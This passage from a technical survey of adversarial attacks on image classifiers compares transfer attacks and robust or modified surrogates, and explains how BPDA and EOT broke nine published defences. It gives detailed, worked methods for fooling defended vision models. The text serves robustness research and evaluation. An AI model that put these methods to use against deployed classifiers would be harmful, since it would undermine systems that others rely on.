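| OPS | 99.8% | 91.2% | 90.4% |

All the iterated attacks mislead the surrogate about equally often, so success on the surrogate barely predicts transfer. The gap between old and new methods is widest on the models least like ResNet-50. On ViT, a standard vision transformer, I-FGSM succeeded on 7.5% of images, MI-FGSM on 14.5% and OPS on 90.6%. OPS also got past DiffPure on 88.9% of images, compared with 44.3% for MEF. Changing the surrogate itself can also help, and the best method that does this averages 86.4%.

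Excluding the surrogates changes the average success rate more for ensembles. A plain ensemble of ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 averages 66.8% over all 13 models but 52.2% over the nine it did not use. On those nine, MI-FGSM with ResNet-50 alone averages 27.7%, so adding three surrogates nearly doubled the success rate. With one surrogate each, MEF averages 69.7% on the same nine models and OPS averages 87.7%. In this comparison, using one network's gradients better raised the success rate more than adding three networks did. The benchmark does not combine methods from different categories, so it does not show how much an ensemble would add to OPS.

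Wang and colleagues also found that several newer attacks do no better than older ones. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after VMI-FGSM, ten have a lower average. Among transformation methods, seven of the 15 listed after DEM, a 2020 extension of random resizing, score lower than DEM. Wang and colleagues attribute this to papers that leave strong baselines out of their comparisons. Some of the newer methods may need less computation, though, since VMI-FGSM and DEM compute several gradients per step. The benchmark doesn't report how much computation each attack needs, although Wang and colleagues recommend that future work do so.

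Their own figures do not support their conclusion that methods which adjust the weights of the surrogates, or reconcile their gradients, outperform plain averaging. On the nine unused models, four such methods (AdaEA, SVRE, SMER and CWA) average between 43.2% and 52.6%, against 52.2% for the plain ensemble. The best of the four leads by only 0.4 points on 1,000 images, which is too little to mean much.

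### The ordinary errors of the defended models

Even weak attacks score about 40% against the adversarially trained model, probably mostly because it mislabels many images even when they are unaltered. The model comes from *Fast is better than free* (2020), which used a fast form of adversarial training on ImageNet classifiers at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. *Fast Propagation is Better* (2023) trained ResNet-50s with another fast method and reports that they mislabel 32% of unaltered images after training at 2/255, 35% at 4/255 and 47% at 8/255. An error rate in the high thirties would therefore not be unusual for the benchmark's model, but only a test on unaltered versions of the same 1,000 images could confirm it.

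The lowest score of any untargeted attack against this model is 38.4%. If the ordinary error rate is 38%, and no attack corrects a wrong label, then I-FGSM (published score 39.7%) misled the model on only about 3% of the images it would otherwise have got right, MI-FGSM (40.6%) on about 4%, and OPS (60.9%) on about 37%. The gap between OPS and the other two attacks is therefore much wider than the published scores suggest.

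Randomised smoothing has a similar floor of about 26%. These two defences account for a quarter of the total used to calculate I-FGSM's average of 21.7%, although the attack probably had almost no effect on either.

### Targeted attacks ten years on

*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) points out that many studies of transfer report only untargeted success and never check which wrong label the target model gives. Targeted attacks also seemed to gain little from the usual methods for improving transfer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on the NIPS contest, describes an entry whose untargeted perturbations misled many undefended public networks about 90% of the time or more. The team left random transformations out of its targeted attack because they severely reduced success even on the surrogates, and its targeted perturbations transferred poorly.

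Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300 steps instead of ten, and some transformation methods work very well with that many steps. The table shows how often each model predicted the attacker's chosen label. The second column of figures is the average over the seven undefended models other than the surrogate.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Other undefended models | Adversarially trained | HGD | Smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
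|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 100.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CFM | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.2% | 54.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 54.0% | 0.2% | 56.3% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| L2T | 100.0% | 77.6% | 0.2% | 86.8% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| OPS | 84.4% | 23.7% | 45.2% | 70.0% | 36.3% | 48.8% | 39.1% |

SU perturbs the whole image and a random crop of it together. CFM mixes the surrogate's internal features for the perturbed image with its features for clean images. The Everywhere attack puts signs of the chosen class in many small regions of the image, so that the target model detects them whichever regions it attends to. Wang and colleagues rank Everywhere first in its category and state that methods designed for targeted attacks generally beat adapted untargeted ones. But in their tests L2T, an adapted untargeted method, does much better than Everywhere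 on every undefended model other than the surrogate.

The 77.6% achieved with one public network is far above the 4% that Liu and colleagues found in 2016, and it was achieved with smaller perturbations. Defences still stop most targeted attacks. Except for OPS, no targeted attack in the benchmark produced the chosen label on more than 0.4% of images against the adversarially trained model or randomised smoothing, or on more than 2.9% against DiffPure. The exception among the defences is HGD, which offered little protection against any attack that transferred well to undefended models.

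The OPS row is hard to believe. OPS produced the chosen label less often than L2T on every undefended model, yet it appears to have done so on 45.2% of images for the adversarially trained model, where every other method is close to zero. The figures for that model and for randomised smoothing are about seven and ten points above the two models' floors of 38% and 26% under untargeted attacks. This would be expected if the row's five defence figures counted any wrong label as a success. Wang and colleagues do not explain these figures. Until someone checks them, neither they nor the row's published average of 37.7% can be taken as evidence of targeted success.

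The plain ensemble transferred surprisingly badly. It produced the chosen label on nearly every image for three of its four surrogates and on 40.4% for the fourth, VGG-16, but on no more than 0.9% for any model outside the ensemble. Liu and colleagues had reached 11% to 46% with their ensembles, but they allowed larger perturbations and tested only on convolutional networks, often ones closely related to the surrogates. With 300 steps and no transformations, the benchmark's attack appears to have overfitted to its four surrogates.

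### Estimating the risk from a few surrogates

A company measuring how vulnerable its classifier is cannot test perturbations from every public network. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose testing with a small set of surrogates, some similar to the company's model and some unlike it. Perturbations from similar surrogates should transfer most often, while those from dissimilar surrogates may reveal weaknesses that the others miss.

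They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment, or CKA. The tester runs the same images through both networks and records, for each network, which pairs of images produce similar internal activations. CKA compares the two patterns and gives a score between 0 and 1. With $M_p$ for the company's model and $S_i$ for a candidate surrogate, the two groups are

$$M_1 = \{S_i : \mathrm{CKA}(S_i, M_p) \ge r_1\}, \qquad M_2 = \{S_i : \mathrm{CKA}(S_i, M_p) \le r_2\}.$$

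Cox and Bunzel suggest thresholds of about 0.55 and 0.35, with at least one surrogate from each group and preferably five or more in total. They would then use regression to estimate overall risk from the measured success rates. They report no experiments, so nobody knows yet how accurate the estimates would be. The thresholds may also be hard to meet, because most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against one another, which leaves few candidates for either group.

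The choice of attack matters as much as the choice of surrogate, but the proposal barely covers it. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, perturbations generated on ResNet-50 mislead VGG-16 on 36.5% of images when the attack is I-FGSM and on 98.8% when it is OPS. A company that chose its surrogates well but tested only with I-FGSM would greatly underestimate its risk.

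## Changing a surrogate so that its perturbations transfer better

An attacker can modify a downloaded public network before using it as a surrogate. Retraining it slightly, or changing how gradients pass back through its layers, can produce perturbations that mislead far more of the other models.

### Slightly robust surrogates

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that targeted perturbations transferred much better from surrogates with a little adversarial training, even though such training makes a network itself harder to attack. They tested ten public versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and nine adversarially trained at L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. They used each version to perturb 1,000 ImageNet pictures towards randomly chosen wrong classes, with 300 steps, momentum, random resizing and a limit of 16/255. The table shows how often other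 models gave the chosen label.

| Target model | Ordinary surrogate | Surrogate trained at 0.1 | Surrogate trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The first three targets are convolutional networks. ViT is a transformer, and CLIP is an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions.

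Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, an L2 budget of 0.1 changes each value by less than a tenth of a brightness step. It is about a sixtieth of the L2 norm that a per-value limit of 4/255 allows. A network trained at that budget is barely defended, but it was the best surrogate for every convolutional target. The transformers were easier to fool with somewhat more robust surrogates, so an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture has to compromise on how robust to make the surrogate. Transfer to ordinary models kept falling as the budget rose beyond 1.

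### Why more robustness can reduce transfer

Springer and colleagues suspected that very robust networks don't use many of the patterns that ordinary networks rely on. A perturbation made on a very robust network would then leave those patterns mostly unchanged, and an ordinary target that relies on them would still classify the image as before.

They tested this with the activations in each network's last layer before the class scores. They took two unrelated pictures and perturbed the second until it produced nearly the same activations as the first on the surrogate. Then they showed both pictures to another network and measured how similar its activations were, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. With VGG-16 as the other network, the average over 9,900 pairs was 0.33 for the ordinary surrogate, 0.53 for the one trained at 0.1, and 0.33 for the one trained at 5. This rise and fall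 matches that of the targeted attacks, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the test doesn't identify which patterns the robust networks ignore.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains the same rise and fall by two properties of the surrogate. One is smoothness, or how little the surrogate's gradient changes as the image changes. The other is gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

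Adversarial training increases smoothness. Near a training image where the loss is at a minimum, the gradient is zero and the worst increase in loss within a budget $\varepsilon$ is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y) - L(x, y) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\varepsilon^2 ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the loss's greatest curvature at that image. Training against the worst perturbation therefore penalises curvature, and a larger budget penalises it more. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, small budgets made models much smoother at little cost in gradient similarity. At larger budgets the models were already smooth and gained little more, while similarity kept declining.

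Similarity and smoothness together accounted for about 90% of the variation in success across the surrogates, with VGG-16 as the target on CIFAR-10. Similarity mattered most at a perturbation size of 4/255, where its correlation with success was 0.92, compared with 0.61 for smoothness. At 16/255 the correlations were closer, at 0.82 and 0.77. This makes sense because a larger perturbation moves the image further from the point where the two models' gradients agreed, and the gradients keep agreeing over a greater distance if the surrogate is smooth.

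Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of similarity to the training data. Adversarial examples differ from natural pictures, so a network trained on them learns a slightly different task from the target's. Other changes to the training data also reduced similarity and transfer. The most informative of these is label smoothing, which replaces a label of 100% "cat" with, say, 90% "cat" and splits the remaining 10% among the other classes. It made the CIFAR-10 surrogates smoother, but success against VGG-16 at 8/255 fell from 71.4% to 44.8%, so smoothness alone is not enough for good transfer.

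The two explanations are compatible. If a network ignores a pattern, its gradient has almost no component along that pattern and is therefore less similar to the gradient of a network that uses the pattern.

Zhang and colleagues also built surrogates without adversarial training that worked better than adversarially trained ones. They combined sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights shift a little, with a penalty on how fast the logits change with the pixels. With perturbations limited to 8/255, plain PGD on their surrogates misled VGG-16 on 96.6% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 82.7% for adversarially trained surrogates. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the rates were 76.6% for their surrogates, 52.1% for adversarially trained ones and 28.7% for ordinary ones.

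### Changing only the backward pass

Retraining a surrogate takes time and data. An option that needs less of both is to change only the rule for computing the gradient, leaving the surrogate's weights and outputs unchanged. The result is no longer the true gradient, but a direction that raises the surrogate's loss slightly less may raise another model's loss more.

The skip gradient method applies to networks such as ResNet, in which each block adds a correction to its input: $z_{i+1} = z_i + f_i(z_i)$. The path that carries $z_i$ forward unchanged is called a skip connection. *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) introduced the method, which shrinks the part of the gradient that passes through the correction:

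$$\frac{\partial z_{i+1}}{\partial z_i} \;\rightarrow\; 1 + \gamma\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_i}, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1 .$$

Suppose two consecutive blocks each have a correction with derivative 0.8. The true gradient through both is 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24, of which 1 comes from the direct path, 1.6 from the paths through one correction and 0.64 from the path through both. With $\gamma$ = 0.5 these parts become 1, 0.8 and 0.16, because each correction on a path halves its contribution.

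The idea came from a small experiment, which *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) also describes, in which perturbations made on ResNet-18 transferred better to VGG-19 when more of the gradient came through the skip connections. The 2020 paper then found that transfer improved across eight surrogates and ten targets, three of them defended. It proposes that this happens because skip connections expose low-level information that different networks share. The method cannot be used on a surrogate without skip connections, such as VGG-16.

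Linear backpropagation changes the treatment of ReLU, the function $\max(0, z)$ that most convolutional networks apply between layers. ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so a unit with a negative input passes back no gradient at all. A tiny surrogate with one brightness value $x$ shows the effect:

$$h = \max(0,\; 2x - 1.2), \qquad s = 0.5 - 3h .$$

Here $s$ is the score of the correct class, and the label is correct as long as $s$ is positive. At $x = 0.5$ the input to ReLU is −0.2, so $h = 0$ and $s = 0.5$. The true gradient of $s$ is −3 × 0 × 2 = 0, so an attacker who follows it leaves $x$ unchanged.

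Linear backpropagation runs the network forward as usual but uses a slope of 1 for ReLU in the backward pass. The gradient becomes −3 × 1 × 2 = −6, so the attacker raises $x$ to lower the score. With a budget of 0.2, $x$ reaches 0.7, the input to ReLU becomes 0.2, and the score falls to 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which makes the label wrong. The corresponding unit in a different network may switch on at a slightly lower $x$, so the same change may work there even when the budget is too small to switch the unit on in the surrogate.

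The drawback of linear backpropagation is that it also passes gradients through units that no small change could switch on. A compromise is to use a smooth derivative, such as the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. For an input of −0.2, the sigmoid gives a slope of 0.45, which shrinks a gradient of −6 to −2.7. For an input of −5, it shrinks the same gradient to −0.04, while linear backpropagation leaves it at −6. Attackers usually apply either rule only to the later layers, because the distortion accumulates with every layer.

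### Retraining the weights or sampling around them

DRA (distribution-relevant attack) fine-tunes an ordinary network so that the gradient of its probability for a class is closer to the direction in which real pictures of that class become more common. An attacker who changes an image in the opposite direction then makes it less typical of its class. Other classifiers trained on similar pictures should therefore be less reliable on it too.

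Two further methods replace the single surrogate with many models that have similar weights. In LGV, the attacker continues training a finished network at a high, constant learning rate so that the weights keep changing, saves copies along the way, and then computes the attack's steps against these copies. In MBA, the attacker fits a probability distribution around the trained weights and draws models from it during the attack. Both methods average out peculiarities of one set of weights, much as methods that sample nearby images average out peculiarities of one image.

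Wang and colleagues' benchmark allows a comparison of these methods at 16/255. By default, they use MI-FGSM as the underlying attack, so the natural baseline is MI-FGSM's result on the unaltered surrogate.

| Method | What changes | Average success on 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Nothing | 38.3% |
| Skip gradient method | Backward pass | 46.5% |
| Linear backpropagation | Backward pass | 46.6% |
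| LGV | Many sets of weights | 58.8% |
| MBA | Many sets of weights | 74.1% |
| DRA | Fine-tuned weights | 86.4% |

The last three methods need further training before the attack, and a method may use a surrogate other than ResNet-50, so the table compares entire attack procedures, not just ways of using the same weights. Excluding the surrogate from the averages would lower each figure by at most about five points, and the large gaps would remain.

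The changed backward passes add about eight points to MI-FGSM with almost no extra computation, while retraining adds 20 to 48 points. DRA still averages less than the 91.2% that OPS achieved by transforming images.

Sampling more models does not always help. When Zhang and colleagues attacked DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 with targeted perturbations at 4/255, LGV raised the success rate from 36.4% to 53.4% for an ordinary surrogate, but standard LGV training lowered it from 64.5% to 60.2% for their best single surrogate. The high learning rate seems to have moved the best surrogate's weights out of a region that was good for transfer.

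Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, adjust the surrogate during the attack itself. Each step of their method, BMAT, changes the perturbation $\delta$ to raise the loss and, at the same time, the surrogate's weights $\theta$ to lower it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\; \min_{\theta}\; \big[ L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \tau\, L(\theta, x, y) \big].$$

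The second term keeps the surrogate accurate on the clean image, and $\tau$ sets its weight. This is a small-scale form of adversarial training on the images under attack, but its output is the perturbation rather than the trained network. After a few such steps, BMAT measures how well the perturbation misleads a second network and uses the result to improve the starting point. It restores the surrogate's original weights before each new round and finishes with an ordinary attack from the learned starting point.

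Liu, Guo and Gao report that BMAT raised success by 26.2% across ten ImageNet targets and 16 existing attacks, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The second network was Inception v3, and two of the ten targets were defended versions of it, so part of the gain may come from checking against a network related to those targets.

### Transfer between adversarially trained models

Springer and colleagues found that perturbations from ordinary surrogates rarely produced the chosen label on adversarially trained targets, and that success rose with the robustness of the surrogate. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, studied this on a larger scale with untargeted attacks. They adversarially trained 36 architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, at a budget of 2/255. The transfer tests used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets,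 each in an ordinary and a robust version. For these tests, they perturbed 2,000 ImageNet images at 16/255.

The table shows the targets' average accuracy, so lower figures mean better transfer. The column for unaltered pictures averages the accuracies the paper gives for each model.

| Targets | Unaltered pictures | Perturbed on ordinary surrogates | Perturbed on robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
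| Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

Robust surrogates were only slightly better than ordinary ones at attacking ordinary targets, but far better at attacking robust targets, whose accuracy they reduced to 13.2%. That figure is low partly because the robust targets were less accurate before the attack. Even relative to initial accuracy, though, robust surrogates did more damage to robust targets, removing about 80% of their accuracy compared with 66% for ordinary targets.

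Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on the same visible parts of objects. In their example, a robust DenseNet-121 responds to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version responds to feather texture and background. A few such pictures illustrate the idea but are not enough evidence to establish it.

The advantage of robust surrogates also disappears when the surrogate and target come from the same architecture family. Perturbations made on an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5%, while those made on a robust DenseNet-121 reduced it to 12.0%. With two sizes of EfficientNet, the accuracies were 14.4% for the ordinary surrogate and 22.9% for the robust one. An attacker who knows the target's family may therefore do better with an ordinary surrogate from that family.

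The perturbation budget matters even more. The attack's limit was eight times the size of the perturbations used in training, and the robust models lost most of their resistance well before that limit. A direct PGD attack at 5/255 reduced the robust DenseNet-201's accuracy to 9.7%. The experiment therefore shows that robust models fail together on large perturbations, but not that they do so on the perturbations they were trained to resist.

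Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested the smaller budget, 4/255, on four adversarially trained classifiers, using 500 pictures that every model labelled correctly before the attack. PGD perturbations made on one robust classifier misled the others on an average of 5.8% of pictures. Direct attacks succeeded on 14% to 42%, depending on the model, so transferred perturbations succeeded on average a little under a fifth as often. OPS, the strongest transfer attack in their comparison, did about as well as PGD, at 5.9%.

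Wang, Zheng and colleagues take the tie between PGD and OPS as evidence that the robust models share weaknesses that even a simple attack can find. The sensitive regions of their robust classifiers overlapped, while those of ordinary classifiers hardly did. But 5.8% is a low success rate, so the paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", describes these classifiers poorly. It better describes defences that clean an image before classifying it. Perturbations made through one cleaning method averaged 80.4% success at 4/255 across eight others and an undefended classifier. All of these systems used the same classifier, and the attacker had access to it.

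At 16/255 their results were quite different. Plain PGD on a robust Swin-B, a transformer, misled four ordinary models on an average of 78.5% of pictures. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the same attack misled the three other models on only 6.2%. The two surrogates differ in architecture as well as training, and one of the four targets was the ordinary Swin-B, so the gap can't be attributed to robustness alone. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also warn that a perturbation this large may simply damage the picture's content. That concern is greater for robust surrogates, since Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from robust networks can change what people see, at an L2 size not much larger than 16/255 allows. Switching to a robust surrogate may therefore make an attacker's perturbations easier to notice.

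### What a published robust model gives an attacker

When a company publishes an adversarially trained classifier, attackers can use it as a surrogate, and the people most exposed are others who rely on similar defences. Wang, Zheng and colleagues point out that a private model may be at risk if its training method is known and someone has released a comparable model. They add that switching at random between several defences protects a model less if the same perturbation works on all of them.

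It is doubtful that releasing one more robust model adds much to the danger. RobustBench already offers robust models for download, and Springer and colleagues needed only public weights. Anyone with a standard training set can use Zhang and colleagues' method to make a surrogate at least as good. The highly robust models that defenders most want to publish are not the best surrogates against ordinary targets. They are mainly useful to an attacker against other robust models, and those attacks rarely work at 4/255.

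The results do not mean that adversarial training makes the trained classifier less safe overall. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests at 4/255, PGD perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 misled its robust counterpart on 0.4% of pictures, and the robust classifiers resisted most perturbations transferred from one another. The robust targets in *Defense That Attacks* did worse than ordinary ones only when the perturbations came from robust surrogates and used a budget far larger than the one in their training.

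A defender who tested the robust models in that experiment with only ordinary surrogates would have measured an accuracy of 48.1% at 16/255. With robust surrogates, which an attacker could use just as easily, accuracy was 13.2%.

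## Replacing the part of a defended classifier that blocks gradients

When one step in a target blocks the gradient, an attacker who has the target's parameters can run the target forward unchanged and replace only that step's derivative. Other attackers alter a surrogate's backward pass in a similar way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) applied this and two related methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of the nine relied on gradients that standard attacks could not use.

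### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradient:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because a step is not differentiable, as with rounding, or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices. A gradient computed for one choice may be a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defence that runs a network many times and feeds each output into the next run. Forty steps that each halve the gradient leave less than a trillionth of it.

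Developers can cause any of these without meaning to, and the failed attack then looks like robustness. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

1. A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
4. Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack misses.
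5. A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate.

Papernot and colleagues' digit classifier trained at 0.15 showed the second sign, since perturbations made on a surrogate misled it more often than perturbations made on the classifier itself.

Finding signs that a model blocks gradients is stronger evidence than finding none. *Fluently Lying* (2026) argues that an object detector built from spiking neurons has informative gradients, partly because white-box attacks damaged it badly while transferred perturbations had almost no effect. But perturbations also fail to transfer when the surrogate is too unlike the target, and the study ran no query-based attacks.

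### A smooth substitute on the backward pass

Many defences put a cleaning step $g$ in front of an ordinary classifier $f$, so that the defended model is $f(g(x))$. The step should remove a perturbation and otherwise leave the picture much as it was, so $g(x) \approx x$. Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, computes $f(g(x))$ exactly on the forward pass. On the backward pass it uses the derivative of a smooth function similar to $g$. The simplest choice is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

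$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})} .$$

The attacker cleans the current image $\hat{x}$, computes the gradient of $f$ at the cleaned version, and uses that gradient to change $\hat{x}$. This takes one line of code in the attack library that Ding, Wang and Jin (2019) describe in *advertorch v0.1*.

Suppose $g$ rounds each brightness value to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels, numbered 0 to 7 and about 36.4 brightness steps apart. A tiny picture has the values 124, 140 and 95, which round to levels 3, 4 and 3. The classifier's score for the correct class is

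$$s = 9 - 2a_1 - a_2 + a_3 ,$$

where $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the levels, and the label is correct while $s$ is positive. Here $s = 2$. Raising 124 very slightly leaves it at level 3, so the true derivative is zero and PGD has no direction to move in.

BPDA skips the rounding in the backward pass and uses the derivatives of $s$, which are −2, −1 and 1. To lower the score, the attacker raises the first two values and lowers the third. A step of 2 gives 126, 142 and 93. These round to the same levels as before, so the score does not change, but the approximate gradient still has the same direction. A second step gives 128, 144 and 91, which round to levels 4, 4 and 2. The score falls to −1 and the label is wrong.

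The forward pass has to keep the rounding. Without it, the score in this example would start at 0.96 and still be 0.08 after a change of 8 brightness steps, so the attacker would wrongly conclude that a budget of 8 was too small. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute for both the forward and backward passes did not work at all against one defence and was many times less effective against another. BPDA's gradients are approximate, so it often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack.

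### Averaging over random transformations

For a defence that transforms each image at random, the attacker works on the average output over the transformations $t$ that the defence might draw. Athalye and colleagues call this expectation over transformation, or EOT. It relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) .$$

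At each step the attacker draws several transformations, computes a gradient through each and averages them. For example, if five draws give gradients of 3, −1, 2, −2 and 3 for one brightness value, the average is 1. An attacker who used only one of those draws, picked at random, would have a 40% chance of changing the brightness in the wrong direction. The attacker needs to know how the defence draws its transformations but not which one it will draw next.

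### The nine defences

Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence on the hardest images for which its developers had claimed robustness, and within the perturbation limits of those claims. They left out two defences with mathematical guarantees and one whose developers claimed only black-box security. The table gives each defence's accuracy under attack. For defences that can be combined with adversarial training, it gives the accuracy without that training.

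| Defence | Gradients | Images and budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet, L2 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, 0.031 | 0% |
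| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, L2 | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | Usable | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Usable | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 15% |

A budget of 0.031 is about 8/255. Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. The classifier kept 50% accuracy under an attack they designed for the encoded values, and 80% when they also used that attack for adversarial training.

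One of their own results was a warning sign. Perturbations transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the 80% to 67%, so a black-box attack had done better than their white-box one. For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced entry $k$ of an $l$-level code with

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big),$$

which rises smoothly once the brightness passes the level. The attack reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 1% at a budget of 0.015. With adversarial training, 30% remained at 0.031, which is worse than adversarial training without the encoding. The network had learned to resist only the weaker attack.

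Chuan Guo and colleagues used five input transformations to clean ImageNet photographs: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of brightness levels, JPEG compression, deleting random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly, and rebuilding the picture from small patches of clean images (quilting). With the best of these, classifiers kept over 60% accuracy under the strongest attack the team tried.

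EOT was enough against cropping, and BPDA with the identity function was enough against JPEG compression and reduced brightness levels. Filling and quilting are random and non-differentiable, so Athalye and colleagues combined the two methods. At the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered, the classifier gave every attacked image the attacker's chosen label. Athalye and colleagues give the typical change per value as 0.05 in one place and 0.005 in another. The smaller figure, a little over one brightness step, fits the other measurements better.

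Random resizing and padding has only 12,528 possible outcomes for each image. Its developers attacked a small fixed set of these, which left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and called an attack on many more "computationally impossible". EOT draws a fresh sample at each step, so it doesn't have to go through every outcome. It reduced accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

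PixelDefend uses an image generator to change each picture into a more probable one before classifying it. Its developers reported 46% accuracy under attack and considered it impractical to compute gradients through the long cleaning procedure. BPDA skips that procedure when computing gradients, and an attack using it reduced accuracy to 9%.

Defense-GAN resisted attack best among the seven defences. It replaces each digit with the closest one that its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect search for the closest digit would leave unchanged. The actual search is imperfect and altered these digits, often undoing the attack, so BPDA succeeded on only 45% of digits.

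Local intrinsic dimensionality can be used to detect adversarial examples, but an attack fooled the detector without computing gradients through it. The attack made high-confidence perturbations on the undefended classifier. The detector accepted 97% of the perturbed images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

Only Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept a substantial share of its accuracy with no sign of obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the accuracy claimed for cascade adversarial training either, but it was only 16% at a perturbation budget where Mądry and colleagues' network keeps over 70%.

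### Adaptive evaluation and the defenders' replies

A defender who claims robustness has to show that no attack succeeds, so one successful attack refutes the claim. Athalye and colleagues therefore ask developers to test their own finished defence with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. They should state the largest perturbation allowed and what the attacker knows, and their claim should not depend on limiting the attacker's computing time.

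They also recommend running several attacks and keeping the best result for each image. If one attack succeeds on the first two of four images and another only on the third, robust accuracy is 25%, although neither attack alone brings it below 50%.

Guo and colleagues replied that their defence may be stronger when the attacker does not know the exact quilting process. That may be true, but it is not white-box robustness, because it depends on keeping the process secret. The attackers in these tests already did not know the random choices made for each image. Ma and colleagues replied that they had never intended local intrinsic dimensionality as a defence, but they had presented the failure of their own adaptive attack as evidence that the detector was hard to evade.

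The objections about computation were stronger, because a full attack on PixelDefend or on every random resizing would have required a lot of it. But the developers had not ruled out approximations that required much less, and these were enough for the attacks to succeed.

### A surrogate and a bypass on the same model

An attacker can also put the smooth substitute into a separate surrogate model and transfer the perturbations to the target. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested both routes on their own defence, which averages the probabilities of an accurate but undefended classifier and a robust one. The undefended classifier contributes 100% for its predicted class and zero for the rest, so its contribution has no useful gradient. The defence also reshapes the robust classifier's logits with a function that is nearly flat in places.

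Bai and colleagues built a smooth version, $\tilde{f}$, from the undefended classifier's ordinary probabilities and mostly unreshaped logits from the robust one. The first route treats $\tilde{f}$ as a surrogate: the attacker computes both the loss and its gradient on it, then tests the perturbation on the real model $f$. The second route attacks

$$\tilde{f}(x) + \mathrm{StopGrad}\big(f(x) - \tilde{f}(x)\big),$$

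where StopGrad makes backpropagation treat the bracket as a constant. On the forward pass the two copies of $\tilde{f}$ cancel and leave the real output. On the backward pass only the gradient of $\tilde{f}$ remains, as in BPDA. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Route | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 69.71% | 41.80% | 58.50% |
| Bypass | 70.08% | 41.91% | 58.62% |

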